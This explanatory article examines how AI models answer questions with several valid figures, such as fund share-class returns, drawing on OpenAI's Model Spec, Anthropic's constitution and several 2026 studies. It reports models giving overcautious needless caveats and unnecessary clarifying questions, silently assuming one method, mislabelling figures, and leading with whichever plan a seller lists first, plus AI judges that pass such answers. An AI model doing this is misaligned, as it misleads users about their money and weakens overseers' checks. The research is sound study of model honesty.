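"Iraq Body Count has documented between 187,000 and 211,000 violent civilian deaths from 2003 to early 2025, and the true number is probably higher. The better-supported estimates of all violent deaths up to mid-2006, including those of combatants, run from about 60,000 to 150,000. A 2006 survey in *The Lancet* estimated 601,000, but it was small, its lead author wouldn't fully explain how the team chose households, and later surveys found far fewer deaths. A 2013 survey that also counted indirect deaths, such as those from disrupted health care, estimated 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, but that figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 48,000 to 751,000."

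The reply mentions the *Lancet* survey because many users will have come across it, and leaving it out could make the answer look uninformed or biased. It leaves out the dispute over names on the forms, which does not affect the total. "60,000 to 150,000" is a range too, but every figure in it covers the same kind of death over the same period.

A narrower question needs a shorter answer. If the user asks only how many civilian deaths Iraq Body Count has documented, the first sentence is enough. If they ask whether the *Lancet* survey was right, the assistant should compare it with the Family Health Survey, because both estimated violent deaths over the same 40 months.

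## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The documents cover honesty, uncertainty and unclear requests in general terms, so applying them to questions whose answer depends on the method takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

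In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. By his account, the new version says a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes a similar rule. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. This nearly rules out silent defaults. But the rule belongs to a new section on memories and other context, so OpenAI was probably thinking more about what a model assumes about its user than about how it measures unemployment.

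In the Spec's example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with the user before paying if a payee's bank details have changed. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. These cases are easy because almost anyone would want the assistant to ask first. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for being this easy, because they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A question with two correct answers, neither of which would do serious harm, is one of the difficult cases.

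The 2025 text contained more general advice on such questions. The assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. It should normally just give a plausible answer to a trivial question, but nearly always ask before doing something expensive or irreversible. In cases between these, it should state any important assumptions and answer.

The 2025 text also ranked the possible results of answering under uncertainty, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for a date the model may get wrong, but less well for "Which is the world's largest economy?" Both "the United States" and "China" would count as confident right answers, so the ranking gives the model no reason to mention more than one.

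### Which rules users and developers can override

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a level of authority. Developers here are the companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers, by saying so explicitly |
| User | Users or developers, by saying so explicitly |
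| Guideline | Users or developers, explicitly or through context |

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and this context overrides the guideline against swearing.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that in the February 2025 version of the spec, stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty were guidelines, while avoiding factual errors was a user-level rule. A user whose terse messages make it clear that they want terse replies could therefore switch off the stated assumptions without mentioning them, but the figure would still have to be right.

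The October 2026 rewrite kept these levels, and guidelines remain weak defaults. But OpenAI lowered the rule on controlling side effects, the unintended results of a model's actions, from root to user level.

Two other changes since October 2025 affect method-dependent questions. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A question about "the" return of a fund can contain such a premise, because the fund may have several returns. Then the October rewrite removed most of the detailed rules on style. According to KIberblick, style should now depend more on the user's preferences, which presumably include how many caveats to add.

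OpenAI still treats needless caveats as a fault. Its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a March 2026 model, list fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" as improvements. The notes don't explain how the model should tell a useful caveat from a useless one.

Models don't always follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range for OpenAI's later GPT-5 models.

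### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a rewritten constitution for Claude in January 2026. It has few strict rules and mostly explains the values and judgment Anthropic hopes Claude will have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October rewrite made the two documents more different.

Anthropic describes honesty as close to being one of the constitution's absolute rules. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by deliberately creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing. It should also be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and avoid being deliberately vague.

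Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should share relevant information by default, even when the user hasn't asked for it. Other considerations can outweigh this, such as the information not being useful enough. A second definition of unemployment is relevant to almost any question about the unemployment rate, so in practice whether Claude should mention it depends mostly on how useful it would be.

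Anthropic also warns against too much caution, such as "adding needless caveats", lecturing people, and refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. The constitution says unhelpful answers have real downsides, so Claude can't assume that listing every method it can think of is safe.

The ban on deception covers only some of the cases in which a model picks a method without telling the user. A model that knows a user wants one figure and gives a more flattering one is creating a false impression on purpose. If the model never notices that there is a choice, it isn't trying to mislead anyone, though the user ends up with the same wrong idea. The duty to share relevant information doesn't cover that case either, because the model can't share an alternative it hasn't noticed.

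### One fund with two returns

Suppose a mutual fund tracks a stock index and comes in two versions, known as share classes. Both hold the same investments but charge different fees. Class A, which brokers sell to individuals, returned 6.8% a year over the past three years. Class I, which is for pension funds and workplace retirement plans, returned 7.5%. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to:

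$10,000 × 1.068³ = $12,182 in Class A

$10,000 × 1.075³ = $12,423 in Class I

A user asks, "What was this fund's three-year return?"

The two documents settle some of what the assistant should do. It shouldn't average the figures and report 7.15%, because nobody earned that return. If the user asks for Class A, it should give the Class A return, even if it remembers that the user's pension plan holds Class I. As KIberblick explains, preferences a model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction from someone with the same or higher authority. If the user asks which class a figure refers to, the assistant must answer accurately.

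Both documents leave the assistant more discretion when the user hasn't named a class and the assistant knows nothing about the user. The assistant could cover the possible meanings by giving both figures, disclose an assumption by giving one figure with its label, or ask which class the user owns. A bare "7.5%" is the hardest reply to defend, since it would probably mislead an individual investor about what they would have earned.

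Giving both figures seems best here because it takes few words: "Class A shares returned 6.8% a year over the past three years, and Class I shares returned 7.5%. They hold the same investments, but Class A charges higher fees."

An assistant with a memory of earlier conversations might know that the user bought Class A shares. It could then give 6.8% first and say why, in case the user has since sold them. If the user wants the figure for an email to colleagues, the email should name the share class without mentioning that the user owns it. Similarly, in one of the Spec's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her coworkers must not reveal it.

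### Comparing the costs

Both companies want the assistant to mention what is useful and leave out what isn't. The formula and numbers below illustrate one way to decide what to include, but neither company uses them.

Let p be the chance that the default method is the one the user needs, d the loss if the user relies on the wrong figure, and r the cost of reading about the alternative. Naming the alternative is worthwhile when:

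(1 − p) × d > r

The left side is the average loss that naming the alternative prevents. An extra 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, so if the user's time is worth $30 an hour, r is about 3 cents.

Suppose the assistant gives the Class I return by default, and 70% of the people who ask need that figure. If the two classes had returned 7.50% and 7.49%, the difference would hardly ever change a decision, so the average loss from seeing the wrong figure might be a cent.

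The loss is much larger with the original figures if the user is about to invest $10,000. Suppose they can buy only Class A, and a rival fund tracking the same index returned 7.2% a year. They see 7.5% and choose the first fund, but then earn the Class A return. If returns stay the same for another three years, they end up with $12,182 instead of the $12,319 they would have had with the rival fund, a loss of $137. Past returns are usually a poor guide to future ones, but here the gap comes mainly from fees, which tend to last.

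| | Trivial difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year returns | 7.50% and 7.49% | 7.5% and 6.8% |
| Chance that the user needs the other figure (1 − p) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from the wrong figure (d) | $0.01 | $137 |
| Average loss prevented | $0.003 | $41 |
| Cost of reading (r) | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Name the alternative? | No | Yes |

In the second case, the assistant should name the alternative even if it is nearly certain the default is right. Even if there is a 99% chance that the user needs Class I, the extra sentence prevents an average loss of $1.37, more than 40 times the cost of reading it. Leaving the sentence out makes sense only if the default is right about 99.98% of the time or more. Confidence about what the user means therefore justifies a short answer only when a mistake would cost little.

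The formula assumes that the reader notices the alternative and uses it correctly. If only one reader in ten did, the benefit would fall from $41 to about $4, which is still plenty. A more serious problem is that the formula covers only one alternative at a time. Someone could use it to justify 20 separate caveats on any question about money, and the reader would probably miss the one that mattered. An assistant also has to guess p and d, so the comparison is most useful when one side is many times larger than the other.

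### When asking is worth the cost

A clarifying question takes more of the user's time than an extra sentence, because the user has to read it, type a reply and wait. If that takes 30 seconds, it costs 25 cents at the same hourly rate, and more if the model repeats its questions, as GPT-5.4 did in the tests by Dutta and colleagues.

For the fund with two share classes, the user gains nothing from the extra 22 cents. A user who knows which class they own can pick the right figure from a reply that gives both, and one who doesn't know would learn more from that reply than from a question they can't answer.

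Asking becomes more attractive as the number of alternatives grows. If reading about each extra share class costs another 3 cents, listing eight costs about as much as asking. This break-even number is not far from the limit of about five that Saparina and Lapata suggested for a list of interpretations, but it would change with a slightly different guess about reading speed or wages.

An assistant should also ask before using the figure for something that would be hard to undo. If it built a 20-page retirement plan on the wrong share class, the user would lose much more than 30 seconds. Mentioning the alternative after placing an order to buy shares would be too late.

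### Spoken answers

A listener can't skim past a caveat. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the 15-word sentence takes six seconds to hear, compared with four to read. The listener also can't glance back at a number, so they have to remember the first figure while hearing the second. But a clarifying question is easier to answer by voice, since saying "Class A" takes a second or two and no typing.

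A voice assistant should therefore give fewer alternatives and ask a clarifying question sooner. It can still give the returns for two share classes in one sentence. If there are five, it could say, "The version most individuals buy returned 6.8% a year. Do you own a different one?" The listener hears a usable answer first and can ignore the question if that answer is enough.

The extra time it takes to listen to an answer matters mainly when little is at stake. It wouldn't justify leaving out the Class A figure for someone about to invest $10,000, because a few seconds of that person's time are worth only cents.

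### Automated pipelines

Some developers use a model as one step in a larger program. OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that an application reads the output and typically needs it in a precise format. A clarifying question would be useless there. If the program expects a number and gets "Which share class do you mean?", it may crash or record an error, and nobody may notice for hours.

Stating the method takes little extra work when a program reads the answer. For example, a program that stores fund returns can have one field for the figure and another for the share class. If the format allows only a number, the model should follow any rule the developer has set. If there is no rule and no safe default, an empty value or an error code would be better than a guess, provided the program can handle one.

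A wrong choice can also cause a much greater loss than in a conversation, because a program can copy the return for the wrong share class into 10,000 client statements, while a person who sees one odd return may look it up. Developers can prevent this by naming the share class in their instructions, which takes a few seconds.

The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on longer tasks that Claude carries out alone, so Claude should look for a way to ask while it continues working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. An agent comparing 200 funds could use Class A throughout, write that at the top of the spreadsheet, and keep the Class I returns in a separate column. The user could then switch classes without having the agent start again.

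### When the user wants one number

When a user writes "just give me the number," the assistant can nearly always follow that instruction and still indicate the method. For example, "6.8% a year (Class A)" gives one number with a two-word label.

If the user insists on the figure and nothing else, the assistant should give only the figure, because users have the right to decide what they want to read. The formula leaves out that right, so by the formula alone, the second return might be worth mentioning even to an annoyed reader, with $137 at stake. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI warns that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but the user still decides. The assistant could reasonably mention the share class once, before the user acts on the number, and then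 drop the subject.

The assistant can still choose the figure that fits the user. If the conversation has made clear that the user is an individual buying through a broker, the one number should be 6.8%, whichever class the data source lists first.

A developer's request for a single number needs more scrutiny, because the developer may benefit from the choice. A brokerage could tell its assistant to always quote Class A, which would suit most of its customers. It could also tell the assistant to quote Class I without a label because 7.5% looks better. Under the constitution, a company that builds on Claude can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against their interests. The second instruction seems to do that.

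OpenAI says in the 2025 Spec that it gives developers "broad latitude" because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. That may work when a chatbot refuses to discuss other companies' products, since customers will notice, but it works less well when a chatbot gives an unlabelled 7.5%, because a customer who has never heard of share classes has no reason to go elsewhere.

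## What models do when a question about investment returns is incomplete

Every mutual fund in India comes in two versions, similar to the two share classes of the made-up fund. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor. The Regular plan holds the same investments but charges higher fees, which include the distributor's commission. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) used price records up to September 30, 2026 to calculate five correct answers to the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?"

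| Plan | How the money goes in and out | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | One lump sum, left in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct | One lump sum, left in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular | One lump sum, with payouts to the investor | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct | 5,000 rupees a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct | One lump sum, left in the fund | 5 years | 15.67% |

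On 1 million rupees (about $11,500) invested for three years, the first two rows differ by about 29,300 rupees, or $340. Comparing the percentages directly can also mislead. The investor with the 15.12% return ends up with 144.1 rupees for every 100 invested, while the investor with the 13.97% return ends up with 147.9. The percentage measures growth only while money is in the fund, and the investor with the higher return took some out along the way.

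The monthly investor's return is two points below the lump-sum return for the same plan and period. Going by the table, the fund grew by about 17% a year in the first two years and 14.7% in the last three, so the monthly investor had less money in the fund when it was growing fastest.

Yadav and colleagues at the financial technology company TIFIN use the term "frame collapse" for cases where a model commits to one interpretation of an incomplete question without establishing that it is the right one or saying which it used. A silent default is one form of this. A mislabel is worse, because the model labels a figure as something it doesn't measure. If a fund's Direct plan returned 14.72%, the answer "the fund returned 14.72%" is true of that plan but doesn't name it, while "the Regular plan returned 14.72%" is false.

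The researchers also rank the possible responses. An assistant should first try to answer for the investor's situation. If it doesn't know the situation, it should state the basis of its figure and name any alternatives that differ materially, such as the other plan. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data can't provide one. Putting disclosure before asking is similar to OpenAI's rule that a model should cover the possible meanings if it can.

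For returns, they count a difference as material if it exceeds 5% of the figure or half a percentage point, whichever is larger. The 0.75-point gap between HDFC's Direct and Regular plans just exceeds the cutoff of 0.74. A fixed cutoff makes answers easy to score, but a gap of 0.73 points would count as immaterial even for someone about to invest their life savings.

### One unclear figure in the data

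In the first of three studies, Yadav and colleagues wrote 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings. A lookup tool returned either a single record with an unclear field name or every candidate figure with a full label. For 14 of the questions, the figure in the single record was not the one the user wanted. On these questions, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B got 96 of 126 answers wrong with the single record and 7 of 126 wrong with the labelled records.

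One user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money people invested minus the money they withdrew. The record contained a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. This was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market gains. GPT-4.1 reported it as a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (one crore is 10 million). The true net inflow was 29,329 crore, so the answer was 2.9 times the correct figure.

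Another question was whether large-cap funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2% and the record listed 7.6% for the index, so all nine answers were yes. But the 7.6% left out dividends. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds.

The comparison between 96 and 7 errors overstates the effect of labels alone, because the labelled records also contained the right figure and the single record did not. A model with only the single record could do well only by noticing the mismatch and saying so. As the researchers acknowledge, it is also reasonable to assume that a lookup tool returns what someone asked it for. Still, only one of 162 answers based on a single record included a question to the user.

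To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the single record but gave its fields descriptive names, so "growth" became "aum_change_cr", for the change in assets under management. They tested this on three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method from the one in the question, mislabels fell from 42 to 10 of 54. When it contained a figure closely related to the right one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, mislabels fell only from 59 to 57 of 72. This evidence is only suggestive, because the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, clear field names mainly prevent the errors that are easiest to notice.

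Newer models did not always do better. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and pointed out the problem or asked a question in 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99, slightly more often than the three older models.

Under the strict grading, an answer that correctly named what its figure measured but mentioned no alternative counted as wrong, even though it would be a stated default. An AI model graded the answers. A finance-trained person regraded 50 of them without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed closely about which were wrong. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

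### Both figures in the data

The second study tested 11 current models using real records for ten funds and collected 3,256 answers. Some questions did not specify the plan, and others did not specify whether the user had invested a lump sum or paid in over time. Two AI models read each answer, and the researchers counted only the answers on which the two agreed.

Most models said what choice the question left open. Of 713 answers that gave a figure for an open question, 149 did not mention that anything was open. Five models gave 140 of those: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always mentioned the open choice, but these two models also judged the answers, so their perfect scores should be treated with some caution. If every answer they disagreed on were counted as not mentioning the choice, Opus 5.5 could have failed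 to mention it in up to 10% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in up to 30%.

In all 81 answers where the model assumed, without saying so, how the money had been invested, it assumed a lump sum, although the user had written that they "have been investing" since 2021. For the HDFC fund, that assumption would overstate a monthly investor's return by two percentage points a year.

When models gave both plans, they usually started with the one in the table's first column, though nothing in the questions favored either plan. Yadav and colleagues showed each model the table with the Direct column first and again with the Regular column first. Of the 145 answers that gave both plans, 130 started with the plan in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

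This is a milder fault than a silent default, since both figures are given and labelled, and the researchers did not test whether readers act on the first one. In a small exploratory comparison, Grok 4.7 also called the Regular plan "the standard plan" 8 times out of 10 when it put that plan first, but never when it put it second.

The order matters because a company that sells funds often controls the table. It could put the plan that earns it a commission in the first column, and the assistant would probably lead with that plan even without being told to. The researchers suggest that the assistant lead with the plan the investor owns. If it doesn't know which plan that is, it should use a fixed order that it discloses and that never favors the seller. The researchers have not tested this.

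### Facts about the investor

In the third study, an AI agent could look up the investor's profile, holdings and fund prices before answering. It was given two questions about selling a fund, and the answer to each depended on a fact that the user left out.

The first investor lives outside India and sells a bond fund for 552,835 rupees, including a gain of 52,835. For non-residents, the tax withheld from the gain is 30%, plus a levy of 4% on the tax:

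52,835 × 30% × 1.04 ≈ 16,485 rupees withheld

552,835 − 16,485 = 536,350 rupees paid into the bank

An agent that assumes the investor lives in India will promise 552,835 rupees.

The second investor does live in India and sells an equity fund with a gain of 266,118 rupees. The first 125,000 rupees of such gains each year are tax-free, but this investor has already used 60,000 of that on other sales, so only 65,000 remains:

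(266,118 − 65,000) × 12.5% × 1.04 ≈ 26,145 rupees of tax

Forgetting the earlier sales gives 18,345 rupees. Applying the rules from before July 2024 gives 23,516.

Yadav and colleagues mainly tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, which they chose because both had failed in trial runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the fact it needed in 3 of 20 runs when it had no prompting or when only a tool's description mentioned the fact. It did so in all 10 runs when a tool or checklist required the fact. When the researchers deleted the investor's country of residence from the profile, the model gave the figure for residents in all 20 runs and never mentioned that anything was missing.

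Models sometimes looked up a fact and then did not use it. In 15 runs Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the investor was a non-resident, but in 14 of them it still repeated a tool's calculation for residents. GPT-4.1 could state the 30% rate when asked directly, yet it quoted the amount before tax in all 10 runs. In the second case it applied rules that had changed after its training data ended. It was right in all 5 runs with the current rule in its instructions and in none of the 5 runs without it.

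Among the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the missing fact unprompted and gave the right amount in all 20 of their runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash also looked it up every time. With only 10 runs per model on two cases, these perfect scores are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. The study therefore shows how such errors can happen but doesn't establish how often they do.

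Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the investment questions carefully but was careless with the single records, so a model that does well on one kind of incomplete question may not do well on another. GPT-6.1 Sol did fairly well in all three studies. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 only in the second.

### Why a check against the data passes these answers

A common safeguard is to check that every number in an answer appears in the source. This catches invented numbers but misses real ones that don't apply to the user. For example, 14.72% is in the fund's records whichever plan the user owns. In exploratory runs, such a check passed 31 of 35 answers that gave monthly investors a lump-sum return.

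Yadav and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge could do better. They had GPT-6.1 Sol grade the 162 answers from the first study and varied the information it received. The field definitions described what each item in the data measured.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
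| The user's intended meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Intended meaning and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Intended meaning, data and field definitions | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Data only | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Data and field definitions | 40 | 42 | 17 |

The judge passed more wrong answers when it was given the data without definitions, probably because the number in the answer matched the number in the record. Adding the definitions fixed most of this for answers that mislabeled a figure. With "growth" defined as a change in assets, the judge could identify that the figure was not a net inflow.

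The last row is the most realistic, since a judge in a real product has no information about what the user meant. All 42 wrong answers that this judge passed were silent defaults in reply to vague questions. The judge had to decide whether each reply answered the question as asked, and a silent default does answer it. Catching silent defaults would require a rule that every answer state its interpretation, which the researchers did not test. The judge also rejected more than a quarter of the acceptable answers, too many for a filter that blocks replies automatically.

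### What prevention costs in extra questions

The researchers also tried to prevent the errors with a prompt that required the model to state, before answering, what the question asked for and what each field in the data measured. They tested this prompt on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, using the single-record questions.

| Result (of 53 answers) | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
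|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions back to the user | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |

The prompt made the model safer mostly by making it ask questions. The model asked even in 21 of the 53 cases where the data was fully labeled and no question was necessary.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong answer. Yadav and colleagues calculate that the prompt is better than both leaving the model alone and always asking, but only if an unnecessary question is between half as bad as a wrong answer and about as bad. For someone investing $10,000, a 30-second question is far less than half as bad as a wrong figure could be, so by this calculation always asking would be better than using the prompt. If someone is only curious about a fund, the model might as well answer. The researchers suggest adding a rule that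 lets the model answer when the data match the question, which seems the obvious improvement.

### How often models disclose a choice

Other tests better show how often models disclose a choice, although most cover different kinds of missing detail. The models Su and Cardie tested often recognized ambiguity but rarely asked about it, and they generally asked even less when given background passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked for clarification on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without relevant Wikipedia text and 2.4% with it. Without the text, it asked about clear questions slightly more often than ambiguous ones.

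Those tests didn't distinguish a stated default from a silent one, but Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did in *Wrong with Confidence*. They removed the person or thing being asked about from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A missing name is much more obvious than a missing method, so models would probably ask for the missing detail less often in questions about returns or unemployment.

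The most relevant test for method-dependent questions comes from Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. They studied models that turn a plain-language request into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request asks for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. There are two reasonable calculations:

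average of the daily prices = ($3 + $1) ÷ 2 = $2.00

average price ÷ average number of days = $6 ÷ 4 = $1.50

The researchers wrote 204 sets of three requests. Two requests in each set specified a method and the third left it open. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to supply the alternatives. Even so, the four models mentioned the choice in only 38% to 70% of the open requests. Their records were worse for giving both results, even when they could compute both:

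| Model | Gave both results when able to compute both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

When a request did specify the method, each model wrongly called the choice of method open at most once in 204 requests. The models did worst on ties. Someone who asks for the top ten customers may not realize that two people share tenth place, and no model gave both versions of the answer in more than one of the 22 sets that tested this.

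Standard tests can hide the problem because they accept only one answer per question, so a correct answer by another valid method is marked wrong. On 79 open questions from BIRD, a widely used database test, accepting either valid method raised the models' combined accuracy from 25% to 57%.

### Whether asking would help

A low rate of clarifying questions is less worrying if the questions would not have helped. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question more than 5% of the time. But of the 609 questions all the agents asked across the whole test, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

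Models can also fail to use the reply. For *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) wrote 173 questions about company accounts that have more than one correct answer. Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its apps business. When the researchers supplied the intended meaning, the five models they tested this way got 90% to 95% of the answers right. When the models had to find the meaning by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, the best of those five got 28.9% right, although the models' questions usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity.

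That gap probably exaggerates how bad the models are at conversation. People who tried 50 of the questions scored only 30%, which suggests that the yes-or-no format makes the task hard for anyone. Real users can also say more than yes or no, for example that they mean the whole company.

A model can avoid asking a clarifying question by giving labelled alternatives. Xu and colleagues tested a procedure in which the model lists the possible meanings of a request, then answers each one separately. In a simulation, this needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The simulated users always recognized which answer they wanted, but real users may not.

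### Research agents and what their users leave out

The rates are similar for agents that write long reports. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and classified each response by whether the agent asked about the missing details, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The table shows results for the versions with the most detail removed, and each range covers three sets of questions.

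| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

One question asked about nebulized (inhaled) tranexamic acid as a treatment for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu-8B wrote a sourced report mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

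Reports lost quality even when they stated an assumption, and in three of four comparisons they lost more than reports by agents that did not notice that anything was missing. This doesn't mean that disclosure makes a report worse. The researchers suggest that agents may notice only the larger gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. The scores also measured how well a report served the original question, so a report gained nothing by letting the reader see that the agent had answered a different one. For a report that takes many searches to write, asking first may still be better, because a reader who spots the wrong assumption has to start again.

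To find out what people leave out of their questions, Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers use DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks and rewrite any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the rewrite added information. Of those 176 rewrites, 45% added scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference (such as a criterion for comparison). About a fifth added more than one kind of information.

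These shares come from three people and only from questions that had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often questions are incomplete. They suggest that users often leave out simpler details than which index or formula to use. They also show why a clarifying question may fail, since a user who doesn't know the technical term can't supply it when asked but might recognize it in an answer.

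### Which alternatives a model can disclose

A model can disclose an alternative only if it has learned about it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, a model asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* could name only Scarlett Johansson, not Sterling Holloway, who voiced it in the 1967 film.

The researchers estimate a model's knowledge by checking whether its answers are consistent. They ask it to list every plausible answer, then to write a more specific question for each one, such as one about the 1967 film. They then ask the model each specific question ten times. If at least six of the ten replies are "Sterling Holloway", they count that as an answer the model can give. This method can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently.

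A model may leave out an alternative answer that it is able to give. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers to 100 ambiguous questions, it listed on average 69% of those it could give once someone had specified the meaning. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap with databases. In 72% to 94% of the cases where a model left out one of the two results, it could compute that result when asked for it directly. In these cases the models failed to disclose an available answer, which better instructions or training might correct. GPT-4.1 probably had no newer rule to disclose when it applied India's old tax rules, so it needed better information.

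*What Is a Clarification?* also derives a rule from the number of valid answers a model can give. The model should decline if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. This rule doesn't fully suit method-dependent questions. A model with several answers can often give them all, each labeled with its method, instead of asking. A model with only one answer should still name its method, because the user may know of an alternative that the model does not. If GPT-4.1 had stated which year's tax rules it was using, an investor who remembered the 2024 change could have caught the error.

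A model may also know that an alternative exists without knowing its value. An assistant that has only the Regular plan's return could say, "The Regular plan returned 13.97% a year over the past three years. The Direct plan charges lower fees, so its return will have been somewhat higher, but I don't have the figure."

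## How readers respond to ranges, caveats and conflicting figures

In most experiments, readers trust a source only slightly less when it admits that a figure is uncertain, though the effect depends a good deal on the wording. Scientists and journalists often worry about this loss of trust, and developers could have the same worry about an assistant that names its method or adds a second figure. Readers also often take in less than the writer intended, and a badly placed caveat can make them reject a correct answer.

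### Five experiments on trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The basic text on unemployment said that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Another version added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third said instead that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated the number and the writers of the report on scales from 1 to 7.

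| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a caveat in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust, but the caveat lowered both. The results were similar for all three topics. One likely reason is that the range limits the error to about 5% either way, while the caveat sets no limit, so readers can imagine a much larger error.

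A second experiment, with 877 people, varied the size of the uncertainty. Some participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Whether the caveat said "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower didn't matter much either. All three ranges were correct and came from the same data. They differed only in how confident a statistician could be that they contained the true number, from 68% for the narrowest to 99.99% for the widest. The text didn't mention this, so readers couldn't tell a narrow range from a more certain estimate. A range therefore depends on a method too, and an assistant that gives one should say what kind it is.

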